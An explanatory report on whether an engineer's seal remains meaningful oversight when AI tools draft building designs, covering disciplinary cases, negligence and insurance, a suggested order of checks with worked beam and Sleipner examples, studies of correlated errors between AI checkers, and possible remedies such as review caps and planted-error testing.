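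The rules depend on work in progress existing long enough for someone to examine it, but in one test described earlier, AI agents took minutes to finish jobs that had taken engineers a day or more. An engineer who wants to review such work in progress has to plan pauses in advance, while the owner is paying for the tool mainly because it works without pausing. Whether the seal should mean something different for such work is a separate question.

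### Complaints and discipline

*Oklahoma State Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors 2026-14A* (2026), a letter from the Oklahoma Attorney General, approves the penalties the board proposed against the firm Ish & Associates over plans bearing the seal of an engineer who had not prepared them. In April 2025 the state health department received a permit application for a public bathing place at an apartment complex. It named Wara Mendieta as the engineer, but the signature didn't match the one on file and the seal appeared to have been altered. Mendieta, who had left the firm in September 2023, complained to the board that the plans were not his work and that he had not authorised them.

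The firm didn't answer the board's requests for information or its subpoenas. After a hearing in January 2026, the board found that the firm and Earnest Isch, whose engineering licence was not current, had affixed a fraudulent seal or caused someone to affix it, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. It proposed fining each of them $20,000. The board had fined both $5,000 in 2010.

The case doesn't involve AI, and it differs from careless review because the engineer never saw the plans. It is still relevant to AI drafting because a permit office relies on the seal to show that a qualified person controlled the work, and this seal didn't show that. If software makes plausible drawings easy to produce, the seal becomes the hardest part of the package to obtain and the part most worth faking. The boards see forgery as a shared problem, since NCEES (2026) has set up a working group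 on fraudulent seals.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published decision disciplining an engineer for sealing AI-made plans, but lawyers have already faced such cases. The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026) suspended a lawyer for six months, after a federal appeals court had done the same. He had submitted a brief containing AI hallucinations and made false statements to the court about his use of AI. The comparison is limited because design errors can be harder to detect than fake citations. A judge can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, and opposing lawyers have good reason to check too. A simple lookup won't expose a wrong floor load, and the error may go unnoticed for decades if the building never carries the full load.

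Boards also discipline few engineers for any reason. Florida's board processed 192 complaints about engineering practice and issued 17 final orders in the year to June 2025, according to Raybon's newsletter. It suspended two licences and revoked none. It renewed 41,603 licences in the same period, about 2,400 for each final order.

Engineers may seal work they haven't controlled more often than the low number of orders suggests, because someone has to notice and complain first. In Oklahoma, the complaint came from the engineer whose seal someone had used. In Bird's case, it came from an architect in a dispute over his fee, and the plans were sound. If an engineer seals an AI draft after a quick look and the owner is happy with the price, nobody has a reason to report it unless something goes wrong.

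In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, proposes four principles for investigating complaints that involve AI. The first is that AI is a tool, so it matters which tool the licensee chose and how they used it. The second is that the technology is moving faster than the law, so investigators should expect inconsistent guidance. The third is that safeguards are part of the work. The fourth is that firms should start with administrative tasks, such as scheduling and summaries, before using AI on anything they seal.

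These are Cornett's opinions, not the council's policy. Her most practical advice is for investigators to ask not just whether the licensee used AI, but whether it was the right tool, whether it was used properly and with adequate oversight, and whether the licensee accepted full responsibility for the output. An engineer can answer those questions only with records. PEGNL's guideline calls for records of the tool's name and version, its role in the work, and the steps the engineer took to validate the result. The guideline also states that engineers cannot use software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings.

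### Negligence and insurance

A client who loses money because of a bad design can sue, and the court will apply a different test from a licensing board's. In a negligence claim, the client normally has to show that the engineer fell below the standard of care, meaning the skill and care of a competent engineer in similar circumstances, and that this caused the loss. The court in *Duncan* stressed that a licensing case requires neither damage nor a causal link. Even so, some litigants cite *Duncan* to argue that an engineer owes a duty simply because of the seal, according to vLex's *Alternate Theories of Liability*, a Missouri legal handbook. The Canadian Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in the highway contractor's case described earlier.

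The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), from the research arm of the main American association of engineering firms, examines how the standard of care applies to AI. It draws on 21 interviews with people from engineering firms, public clients, insurers, law firms, technology companies and licensing bodies. The legal and insurance professionals consistently said that a firm becomes liable when it relies on a wrong AI output without reasonable professional review, and that using AI does not by itself create liability. The licensing officials added that responsible charge goes beyond reviewing final deliverables, which is also NSPE's position.

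These are informed opinions from a small group that the institute chose deliberately, and it warns against treating them as representative of the whole profession. Its chapter on liability contains no claims data, so it can't show whether insurers have started paying for AI errors, or how much. The chapter advises firms to reassess their insurance cover periodically as they use more AI.

Interviewees expected documentation to matter more. Most wanted firms to record the engineer's judgement, including which assumptions the engineer accepted or rejected and why, rather than every exchange with an AI tool. For the Austin beam, one line recording that the engineer had checked the 125-pound storage load against the brief would be more useful in court than a long transcript of prompts. Under North Carolina's guidelines, licensees should also keep the data inputs and outputs, so a firm working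 there would need both.

The standard of care may also rise as AI checking improves. The institute notes that firms could in future have to explain why they did not use a particular AI-assisted review. If most competent engineers run a program that reliably finds undersized beams, an engineer who doesn't run it and misses one will be harder to defend. The ordinary tools described earlier are not yet that reliable across a whole code, so this argument is stronger for narrow checks, such as clash detection, than for full compliance.

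Contracts can raise the standard sooner. Some infrastructure owners have begun to add clauses on acceptable AI use, disclosure and approval, according to the ACEC Research Institute. An engineer who breaks such a clause may be liable to the client even if the design is sound. Other clauses promise the "highest" or "best" standard of service. ACEC Florida's *Priority Legislation* describes an unsuccessful bill that would have replaced such wording with a standard based on the skill of a competent design professional, partly because engineers had trouble insuring against the stricter promises. If a firm advertises AI-checked drawings as free of errors and lets that promise into the contract, its insurance might not cover a client's claim that the promise was broken.

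## In what order should the checks be done, and what gets through them all?

Licensing boards tell engineers to verify AI-drafted work before sealing it, but they don't give an order for the checks, and no other published guide seems to cover the whole job. The sequence below combines steps from standards, board guidance and accident investigations, but their order is mostly inference.

| Step | Faults it should catch | Support |
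|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the design basis (use, loads, site, code edition) | An office load in a file room, a snow load from another county | The American loading standard ties loads to the intended use. Doing this first is inference. |
| 2. Check the model's completeness and labels | Missing data, a dining room labelled "storage" | Singapore's portal tests models for missing properties. Comparing labels with the brief is inference. |
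| 3. Run the rule checks | Narrow doors, missing exits | Common practice |
| 4. Run the clash tests | A duct through a beam | Common practice |
| 5. Recalculate key members independently | Errors in the analysis model | The NCEES statement on AI and several accident investigations |
| 6. Trace the load path by hand | Missing loads, beams with nothing under them | Engineering guidance on hand calculations. Making it a separate step is inference. |
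| 7. Review what software can't judge | Unreasonable fire assumptions, omissions | Newfoundland and Labrador's guideline asks for closer human review where full verification isn't practical. |
| 8. Record the evidence | Checks that nobody did | North Carolina's and Newfoundland and Labrador's guidelines |

The design basis comes first because a mistake there makes every later result unreliable. The engineer can put it on a page or two, listing each room with its use, its design load and the part of the brief that supports them. Standard load tables don't always give the figure. *UFC 3-310-01* (2005), a set of structural criteria for American military buildings, gives 50 pounds per square foot for offices but requires heavier loads for file and computer rooms "based on anticipated occupancy", so someone has to ask the owner what will go in them. The load for a raised access floor also depends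 on its use. The International Code Council's *2024 IBC Significant Changes* (2024) lists 50 pounds per square foot for office use and 100 for computer use.

The engineer can then compare the room labels in the model with this list before running any rules. In the restaurant described earlier, this comparison would catch the dining room labelled "storage", which passed the exit rules.

Clash tests follow the rule checks because fixing a breach often moves walls and doors, which can create new overlaps. The structural recalculation comes after the clashes are settled, since the team may have cut a hole in a beam to let a duct through.

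Few engineers have time to recalculate every beam in a large building, so most will have to choose a sample. Obvious choices are members with utilisation ratios near 1.0 and columns and beams that hold up many others. The sample should also include some members with low ratios, because a wrong load can give an overloaded beam a low ratio. The engineer should take the loads from the list made in the first step, not from the AI's calculation file.

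To trace a load path, the engineer follows a load, such as the weight of a rooftop air-conditioning unit, down through the beams and columns to the foundations. The total load at the bottom should match an estimate from the floor areas. A 500-square-metre floor weighing 4 kilonewtons (kN) per square metre should add 2,000 kN. If the program shows only 1,700 kN for that floor, it has left out the equivalent of 75 square metres. The AI system that Geng and colleagues tested on building frames sometimes omitted loads in this way.

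The final record should also list what nobody checked. The sealed letters for the Florida bridge, for example, didn't mention that the peer review had skipped the joints.

If the design is revised later, checking restarts from the earliest step the revision affects. *Trust but verify* (Thibault, 2026) describes a Californian contractor, Novo Construction, that uses an AI tool to compare drawing packages. Such a comparison can show a new stair opening on the architect's sheet, but someone still has to realise that the beam beside it has lost part of its sideways support.

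### The same beam under an office and under book stacks

The main American source for structural loads is ASCE's *Minimum Design Loads and Associated Criteria for Buildings and Other Structures*, usually called ASCE 7. It requires designers to use the largest load they expect from the intended use, and never less than the minimum in its table. For ordinary floors, its usual combination multiplies the dead load (the permanent weight) by 1.2 and the live load (people, furniture and contents) by 1.6. The live load factor is larger because what people will put in a room is less certain.

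Take a beam 6 metres long that rests on a support at each end and carries a strip of floor 3 metres wide. The dead load is 4 kPa, including the beam itself (1 kPa is about 21 pounds per square foot). The beam can resist a bending moment of 130 kNm. For a uniform load, the largest moment is at the middle of the span:

moment = (1.2 × dead load + 1.6 × live load) × width × span² / 8

ASCE 7's minimum live load for offices is 2.4 kPa. The factored load is 1.2 × 4 + 1.6 × 2.4 = 8.64 kPa, which gives a moment of 8.64 × 3 × 36/8, or about 117 kNm. The utilisation ratio is 117/130 = 0.90, so the beam passes.

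| Use of the room | Live load | Factored moment | Utilisation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 2.40 kPa | 117 kNm | 0.90 |
| Office, with a separate partition allowance | 2.40 + 0.72 kPa | 132 kNm | 1.02 |
| Library reading room | 2.87 kPa | 127 kNm | 0.98 |
| Library stacks | 7.18 kPa | 220 kNm | 1.69 |

If the room will hold library stacks, the beam fails badly. Even without the safety factors, the dead load and a full load of books produce a bending moment of about 151 kNm, so the code's safety margin doesn't cover the mistake. The label "library" isn't enough to show whether the beam is adequate, because the same beam barely passes under a reading room.

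The second row shows that even the office result depends on whether the 4 kPa of dead load already includes partitions. The 2024 International Building Code requires a partition load of at least 0.72 kPa in office buildings, whether or not the drawings show partitions, according to section 1607.5 as quoted by LicensedToPEe, a structural engineer on the Eng-Tips forum. If the dead load includes partitions, the ratio stays at about 0.9, but if it doesn't, the beam fails by a small margin. The code drops the requirement where the live load is at least 80 pounds per square foot (3.8 kPa), so it doesn't affect the stacks.

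Suppose the drafting tool has entered the stack room as an office. The structural program calculates 0.90 and reports a pass. Any check that starts from the stated load repeats the mistake, as with the file room in the Austin office, and clash detection finds nothing because the shelves fit in the room. Someone who reads the floor plan closely might notice the shelves, but the only dependable way to catch the error is to compare the load with the owner's brief.

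### When the analysis model is wrong

In the beam example, the program calculates correctly from a wrong load. The analysis can also be wrong when the loads are right, as happened with Sleipner A, a platform for a North Sea gas field. Its concrete base sank in a fjord off Stavanger on August 23, 1991, while the builder was testing it by lowering it into the water. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, put the total economic loss at about $700 million.

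The base consisted of tall concrete cells standing side by side. The failure began in a tricell, the small triangular space where three cells meet. The designers had divided the whole structure into 23,000 finite elements, small pieces for which a computer calculates the forces. Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991) reports that Statoil, the field's operator, found that the calculated shear forces in the area that failed were only 53% of the correct values.

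The true shear was therefore 1/0.53, or about 1.9 times the calculated shear, so a wall with a calculated shear ratio of 0.80 would have had a true ratio of about 1.5. According to Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, the wall that failed had no stirrups (steel links that help concrete resist shear) because the computer analysis had seriously underestimated the forces. The tricell could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued higher up the wall.

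A rough hand calculation could have shown that something was wrong. A wall under even pressure passes half its load to the support at each end. Suppose, in round numbers, that the wall spans 4 metres under 65 metres of water, a pressure of about 650 kPa. The shear at each end is then 650 × 4/2 = 1,300 kN for each metre of height. A program with Sleipner's error would give about 690 kN. Hand calculations are too crude to settle whether 1,300 or 1,200 is right, but the gap between 1,300 and 690 needs an explanation.

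Rerunning the same model in a different program might not have helped, because the second program could have started from the same poorly shaped elements. Similarly, if an AI-drafted analysis model leaves out a girder, every program that reads the file will leave it out too. The check is independent only if the engineer models the structure again from the drawings.

A correct force calculation alone would not have saved the platform. Statoil found three errors: the faulty analysis, badly detailed reinforcement, and a joint that nobody had designed separately from the walls beside it. Its investigators concluded that the joint would have been wrong even with the right forces, because it needed its own detailed analysis. The engineer's list of members to recalculate should therefore include connections.

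Statoil also found that the engineering relied on the computer analysis, with few independent evaluations of the results. It said checks by the builder (Norwegian Contractors) and a subcontractor should have revealed the errors. Statoil had an interest in blaming its contractors, but there is little dispute about the cause of the failure. The builder's own inquiry reached the same main conclusion, and full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed it, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner Sinking and Draugen* (2018).

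Later advice supports keeping the early rough calculations and comparing them with the computer's results. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997) recommends better coordination between the preliminary design and the full computer analysis. *NBC Number 06* (2016), an exercise that the engineering simulation association NAFEMS based on the platform, includes hand calculations among the ways to check computed stresses.

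### How many errors are left?

Suppose a design has 20 errors and goes through three independent checks, which catch 70%, 50% and 60% of the errors that reach them. The first check leaves 6 errors, the second leaves 3, and the third leaves 1.2:

20 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2

This is an average. Each error has a 6% chance of surviving, so the checks have about a 29% chance of catching all 20. The rates are invented, but the example shows why several mediocre checks can do better than one good one. Together they catch 94% of the errors, while the best of them alone catches 70%.

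Now suppose that 2 of the 20 errors are invisible to all three checks, like the office load under the stacks when every checker uses the same calculation file. The other 18 are as easy to catch as before, so 18 × 0.06 = 1.08 remain. Adding the two invisible errors, about 3.1 get through, more than two and a half times as many as when the checks could catch all 20.

A fourth check hardly helps if it misses the same kinds of errors as the first three. If it catches 60% of the remaining visible errors, it reduces them from 1.08 to 0.43, but the total only falls to 2.4 because the two invisible errors remain. A check that catches only half of the invisible errors does slightly better, reducing the total to about 2.1. This is the best argument for spending time on the design basis. Reading the brief may find few errors, but the later checks miss them.

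The order of the checks affects this sum only because one check can change the detection rate of another. For example, rule-checking software will catch fewer breaches in a model with wrong room labels, so correcting the labels before running it raises its detection rate.

Some errors get through every check because everyone has the same wrong information. If the owner's brief calls the room an office and the owner later fills it with book stacks, every check will have been correct on the day the engineer sealed the design. A sign in the building can help. The City of Bellevue's *International Building Code Section 1607.3 amended to add subsection 1607.3.1* (2020) requires owners of commercial and industrial buildings to post the design live load wherever it exceeds 125 pounds per square foot. But an office floor, designed for 50, wouldn't need a sign, so the rule wouldn't warn a tenant about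 to move in book stacks, which need a floor designed for 150.

### When one AI checks another

A second AI model is an easy way to add a check, but its mistakes may not be independent of the first model's. *In re Mitchell* (Kline, 2026) describes a disciplinary case in which a patent lawyer used one AI tool to draft a court document and a second to review it, but false citations still reached the court.

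The lawyer, Brian Mitchell, represented Magpul, a maker of firearms accessories, in a patent suit in 2025. He asked an AI tool to find supporting quotations in records he had uploaded, confirm that they were word for word, and double-check its work. He then submitted the results to a second tool. Two of the 22 citations to the patents' written descriptions were real, and none of the 26 citations to the patents' application histories were, according to Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI*. Mitchell told the judge that both tools were "top of the line" and that the second had "compounded the problem".

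The opposing lawyers found the errors. In Magpul and Mission First Tactical's *Joint Status Report* (2025), Mitchell took full responsibility and admitted that he had not checked the citations thoroughly enough against the source documents. In August 2026, the US patent office posted an order publicly reprimanding him (Nikolaidis, 2026, *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites*). An ordinary text search for each quotation, though far simpler than a second language model, would probably have exposed most of the fabrications because it would have compared the draft with the records themselves.

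One case can't show how often a second model fails, and both tools are now more than a year old. Several studies have measured shared errors more systematically, though none used building designs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

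Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is what independent checkers would both miss, and the second is the extra they miss because their errors are correlated. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts 10% of false claims. Out of 1,000 false claims, they would both accept 10 if they were independent, 33 if the correlation between their errors were 0.26, and 42 if it were 0.36.

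Gorbett and colleagues used signals inside the models to measure those two correlations, which are averages over pairs of models from the same family and from different families. Choosing a different family made errors less alike but hardly reduced the number that both models missed. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9% in mixed pairs. With another way of reading the same signals, mixed pairs did slightly worse. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so an engineer would gain more by choosing an accurate checker than by simply choosing another company's. The 15 models judged fixed claims, and Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may correlate more when one model checks another's writing.

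They also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. The user gives each model a claim and its opposite separately, such as "this beam is strong enough" and "this beam is not strong enough". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. For written answers, the test exposed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. It can't expose an error when both models consistently agree on the same wrong answer, as they would if both used the office load.

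Adding more models brings smaller and smaller gains. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models to judge how pairs of sentences were related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one shared error would have been expected. The panel was worth about two independent votes. Some of these errors are debatable, because the "right" answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Answers to mathematics problems are less open to debate, and Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 such problems. The correlations between pairs of models would have predicted about seven.

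Other results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined how three leading models checked AI agents' work against set criteria. Their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, was strict on coding tasks and often treated optional conditions as requirements. But a 21% overlap isn't necessarily close to independence. If two models are each wrong on 10% of items, and both are wrong on 21% of the items that at least one gets wrong, then both are wrong on about 3.5% of all items, compared with 1% if their errors were independent.

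*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to the situation of a drafter and a checker. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written them found 42.7% of the errors. One review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7% and missed the other 43%. The gain may come partly from the second model's ability, because the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone, and a small, cheap model from another company was no better than the original.

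The original model's reviews also left out the request that prompted the work. A second model checking a building design needs the owner's own brief, because the drafting tool's summary may already misdescribe the stack room as an office.

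## Is one engineer's seal still oversight when machines produce the designs in bulk?

A licensed engineer still has to seal an AI-drafted design, however many programs have checked it. When people did all the drafting, their speed limited how many designs reached that engineer. AI tools are removing that limit, since some jobs that took engineers a day or more now take minutes. The engineer's review then becomes the slowest step, and the owner has a reason to want it shortened.

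### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs competence, information and time to recognise a faulty design, and the power and incentive to refuse it. The seal secures some of these conditions much better than others.

A licence is good evidence of competence, but often only of general competence. The structural task force of NCEES (2026), the council of licensing boards, counts 17 jurisdictions that license structural engineers separately, 12 of which reserve certain buildings for them. Elsewhere, engineers mostly have to judge for themselves whether a structural job is within their competence. Passing a design examination also doesn't prove that an engineer can find a wrong load in someone else's calculations.

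The engineer can demand the owner's brief, the analysis files and the simulation records before sealing anything, but a permit office can't tell from the seal whether the engineer did. An engineer who received only the structural drawings and calculations for the Austin office might never learn that an upstairs room was meant for storing files.

Time is the least protected condition. None of the licensing texts described earlier sets a minimum number of hours for a review.

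An engineer's power to refuse to seal plans is considerable, because a project that needs sealed plans can't get a permit without them. But the owner can go to someone else. In Bird's case in Missouri, the client did so after an architect withheld his seal in a dispute over money. If the engineer works for a firm, a licensed colleague may also be willing to sign instead.

An engineer's incentive to refuse a design depends on how the engineer is paid. At a flat fee of $2,000 per design, sealing 45 designs a year brings in $90,000 and sealing 900 brings in $1.8 million. An engineer who refuses a design could lose that fee and all of the client's later projects. An hourly rate removes the reward for rushing, but an owner comparing prices will probably prefer the flat fee.

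### Forty-five designs or nine hundred

An engineer who works 1,800 hours a year can spend 40 hours on each of 45 designs, or 2 hours on each of 900. Meetings, site visits and correspondence would leave even less time for each design.

In a building with 300 beams, two hours gives the engineer 24 seconds per beam and no time for the columns, the connections or the brief. Two hours is also too short to clear the software's false alarms. In the earlier example of a rule checker that was right about 92% of items, dismissing the 78 false alarms took six and a half hours. Even with forty hours, the engineer would spend 37.5 of them reading the filtered list of 1,125 clash reports at two minutes each.

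A shorter review might be acceptable if the drafts had fewer faults. Suppose, using invented rates, that a 40-hour review catches 80% of faults and a 2-hour review catches 30%. If each draft contains five faults, one remains after the long review and 3.5 after the short one. For the short review to leave only one, the draft could contain only about 1.4 faults to begin with, a reduction of 71%. The real reduction might need to be larger, because people tend to miss a bigger share of faults as faults become rarer. Nobody can tell whether a drafting tool has improved that much without measuring the faults in its drafts.

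### Fees and plan stamping

Reviewers' hours seldom become public, but the fee cut in the Florida bridge review gives a rough idea of how much a lower fee can reduce them. At an assumed rate of $150 an hour, Louis Berger's original bid would have paid for about 730 hours, and the price it accepted would have paid for about 410. This is only one case, so it doesn't show how fees affect reviews in general.

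Plan stamping means sealing plans that the licensee neither prepared nor supervised. The disciplinary cases described earlier are a poor guide to how often this happens in bulk, because none involved an engineer who sealed hundreds of designs a year.

Boards that rely on complaints could easily overlook an engineer who seals 900 designs in a year. A complaint usually concerns one project, and the file for that project might show two hours of plausible work. Investigators won't learn about the other 899 designs unless they ask for a list of everything the engineer sealed that year.

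### Can liability make up for lost control?

The professional bodies mostly believe the seal can still serve as oversight when AI drafts the designs. NSPE's ethics board accepts AI-drafted plans if the engineer stays in responsible charge, and the architects' council, NCARB, takes a similar view. They argue, in part, that the person who seals a design can lose a licence or be sued over it, and so has good reason to refuse bad work.

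Engineers also have long experience of sealing work they didn't draw. They have relied on junior staff for generations and on structural analysis software for decades. But with conventional software, the engineer normally chooses the loads and describes the frame, and the program does the arithmetic. An AI tool may choose the loads as well. A junior engineer may also choose loads, but can't produce 900 designs a year.

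A further argument is that software could free engineers for work that needs judgement. Suppose a program can do 30 of the 40 hours of checking as well as the engineer can. The engineer could then spend the other ten hours on each of 180 designs, with no loss of thoroughness. That is four times as many designs as before, but far short of 900. The gain also depends on the program matching the engineer on those 30 hours of routine checks. The check for rooms with too few doors did not meet that standard, since it missed 21 of 25 faulty rooms.

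The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, despite having had little control over what the system did. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447. An engineer who has two hours to review a complete building, and whose seal brings liability for all of it, could end up in much the same position.

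Defenders of the seal can reply that an engineer has more choice than a pilot whose autopilot disconnects over the ocean, because the engineer sees the design before accepting responsibility for it and can decline. The court that rejected Gillum's defence in the Hyatt case would probably have even less sympathy for an engineer who chose to take on 900 designs.

That reply justifies holding the engineer responsible, but it doesn't show that the engineer will catch the errors. A seal identifies someone who must answer for a bad design, and it is supposed to mean that a competent person controlled the work. An engineer can answer for any number of designs, at least until claims exceed the engineer's insurance and assets, but controlling the work takes time. If a floor fails, the client may recover the cost of repairs even from an engineer who barely looked at the drawings, but the safety of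 the people on the floor depended on the engineer checking the design beforehand.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) gives a broader reason to doubt the reviewer. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Some restrict only decisions made "solely" by a machine, so any nominal human involvement satisfies their wording. Others insist that people keep their discretion, or call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it.

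Green identifies three requirements in policies on meaningful oversight: people must be able to override the algorithm, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information themselves. He finds little evidence that any of these works reliably.

- *Overriding.* American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, which led to inflated detention rates. Police in London had the opposite problem with face recognition. They judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate.
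- *Understanding.* In some experiments, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Another study found that making a model transparent reduced people's ability to detect and correct its errors.
- *Weighing all the information.* Automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

Green concludes from this that oversight rules fail to help and also do harm, because they make flawed systems seem safe and shift blame from the agencies and vendors who chose those systems to the staff who use them.

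Most of this evidence comes from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. A judge can't independently work out the right answer when making the decision, but an engineer can recalculate a beam. Green also mentions an exception, in which staff using a child welfare algorithm in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of its errors. And he is criticising human judgement at the moment an algorithm gives its result, whereas responsible charge is supposed to begin much earlier, with the choice of loads and structural system.

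These replies work for an engineer who has 40 hours and uses them to recalculate, but not for one who has 24 seconds per beam and can only judge whether the answer looks right, much as the London police did with faces.

Green, citing a 1983 paper by Bainbridge, says that automating part of a job can also make the rest harder and cause people's skills to deteriorate. In structural engineering, the effect could begin before an engineer is licensed. The standard route to a structural licence in the model law, as revised in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), includes four years of acceptable structural experience after a bachelor's degree. A trainee who spends those years accepting AI-drafted frames may never develop the feel for beam depth that lets a reviewer spot a bad beam quickly.

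The boards have some protection against this. The model rules require experience to show that the applicant applied engineering principles to practical problems, so a board could refuse to count years spent only approving the software's designs. Firms could also have trainees design some members by hand before seeing the software's answer. That would use up some of the time AI saves, and a firm competing on price might not do it.

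### Ways to supplement the seal

A cap on the number of designs an engineer may seal would directly address the shortage of review time, but it would be crude because a garage and a hospital would each count as one design. A cap based on hours would be fairer but harder to enforce. Either cap would raise prices for owners, and a firm could evade it by hiring more licensees just to seal designs.

A sensible first step would be to count how many designs each engineer seals. Permit offices already receive the name of the engineer on every sealed drawing. If they passed the names to the licensing board, the board could see who was sealing 900 designs a year and ask how they managed it. Insurers could ask the same question on their application forms and set premiums accordingly, which would weaken the incentive to seal in bulk. The main difficulty would be combining records from hundreds of local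 offices. But the boards may not have much political support for new powers. ACEC, the engineering firms' association, reported in NCEES's *Minutes of the Participating Organizations Liaison Council* (2026) that a Florida bill in early 2026 proposed phasing out licensing boards, including the engineering board by 2033. ACEC didn't expect the bill to pass.

Guidelines from North Carolina and from Newfoundland and Labrador already ask engineers to keep records of their review. Logs are easy to keep and would help an investigator after a complaint. But they don't give engineers more time to review, and the software that drafted the design could also write a convincing log. A hand calculation that disagrees with the program's answer, followed by a corrected drawing, is much better evidence of review than a list of ticked boxes.

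A board could use the log to check how often the engineer disagreed with the machine, but that rate is useful only alongside an independent measure of how many faults there were to find. A low rate of changes could mean that the engineer wasn't looking or that the drafts were good. Some of the guidance documents that Green surveyed treat a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Setting such a target for building designs would also encourage engineers to make pointless changes.

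A firm can estimate how many errors an engineer misses by planting some in the designs. Airports test security screeners this way, by sometimes showing them an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag. Suppose a firm plants 20 errors across several designs and the engineer finds 14 of them, or 70%. If the engineer also finds seven real errors, and the real ones are about as hard to find as the planted ones, there were probably about 7/0.7 = 10 real errors, so about three remain.

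If an engineer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%. A larger test, with 70 of 100 found, would narrow the range to between 60% and 78%. The planted errors need to include wrong loads and missing equipment as well as narrow doors, or the test will overstate how much the reviewer catches. The firm also has to remove every planted error before the drawings go out, since a forgotten one could end up in the building. Even so, planted errors would show whether a two-hour review works, which no log or declaration can do. They might also keep reviewers more alert by making faults less rare.

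Approving standard designs would save the most time. If 900 houses follow one design, an engineer could spend 200 hours on the design and one hour adapting it to each site, for a total of 1,100 hours. That fits easily into a working year, and the engineer spends five times as long on the common design as in a 40-hour review. But one missed error would be repeated in all 900 houses. The hour for each site has to cover soil, snow, wind and local code amendments, so the method suits small repeated buildings on similar sites. It does little for a custom office, and an AI tool that varies the plan slightly for every client would undermine it.

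Certifying the tools would give engineers better information about which errors to expect. Keeping the certificates up to date would be expensive, because a certificate for one version may not apply to the next, and a language model can get the same job right on one run and wrong on another. Owners and engineers might also check less because a tool is certified.

Green's remedy is broader than product certification. He proposes "institutional oversight", which would require a government agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to obtain approval after public review before adopting it. Applied to building design, this would mean testing the engineer and the tool together at the firm's intended pace. A firm that wanted to seal 900 designs a year would have to show that its engineers still caught planted faults with two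 hours per design. This extends Green's idea, since he wrote about government decisions, and few small firms could afford a full public process. A licensing board could require a shorter version from firms above a certain volume.

### Which designs should get a second engineer?

Independent review adds another competent person, and one with a better incentive if an authority appoints and pays the reviewer, as often happens in Germany. It is also the most expensive remedy. If one engineer seals 900 designs and a tenth of them need a 40-hour independent review, the reviews take 3,600 hours, which is two more engineers working full time. Japan's experience after the Aneha scandal shows the danger of requiring such reviews before there are enough people to do them. A rule requiring independent review therefore needs a threshold.

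One possible threshold for requiring independent review is the definition of a "significant structure" put to NCEES's annual meeting in August 2026. The task force wrote it for states that want to reserve some buildings for licensed structural engineers, so this would be a new use. Illinois and Hawaii already require a structural engineer for nearly all structures, while the other ten jurisdictions with restrictions each define the restricted structures differently.

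The proposed definition covers essential facilities, such as fire stations and hospitals with emergency surgery. It also includes places of public assembly for more than 300 people, schools for more than 250, and any building with more than 5,000 occupants. Other normally occupied buildings qualify if they have at least four storeys, rise more than 45 feet, or cover more than 200,000 square feet. Buildings in areas of high earthquake risk (Seismic Design Category D and above) and bridge spans longer than 300 feet also qualify.

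Here is how the listed thresholds would apply to some of the structures discussed earlier.

| Structure | Meets a listed threshold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two-storey office in Austin | No | Too small, and in an area of low earthquake risk |
| The same office in Los Angeles | Yes | High earthquake risk |
| Restaurant with a dining room for 200 | No | The assembly threshold is more than 300 people |
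| Ten-storey block of flats | Yes | At least four storeys |
| Florida International University bridge | Not by span | The main span was 174 feet |

The bridge is an awkward case because the task force cites its collapse among the failures that show the need for engineering judgement. The definition could still cover it, since the list of examples is not exhaustive and the general wording includes bridges that need advanced analysis or would seriously endanger life if they failed. A threshold for mandatory review would need to be clearer.

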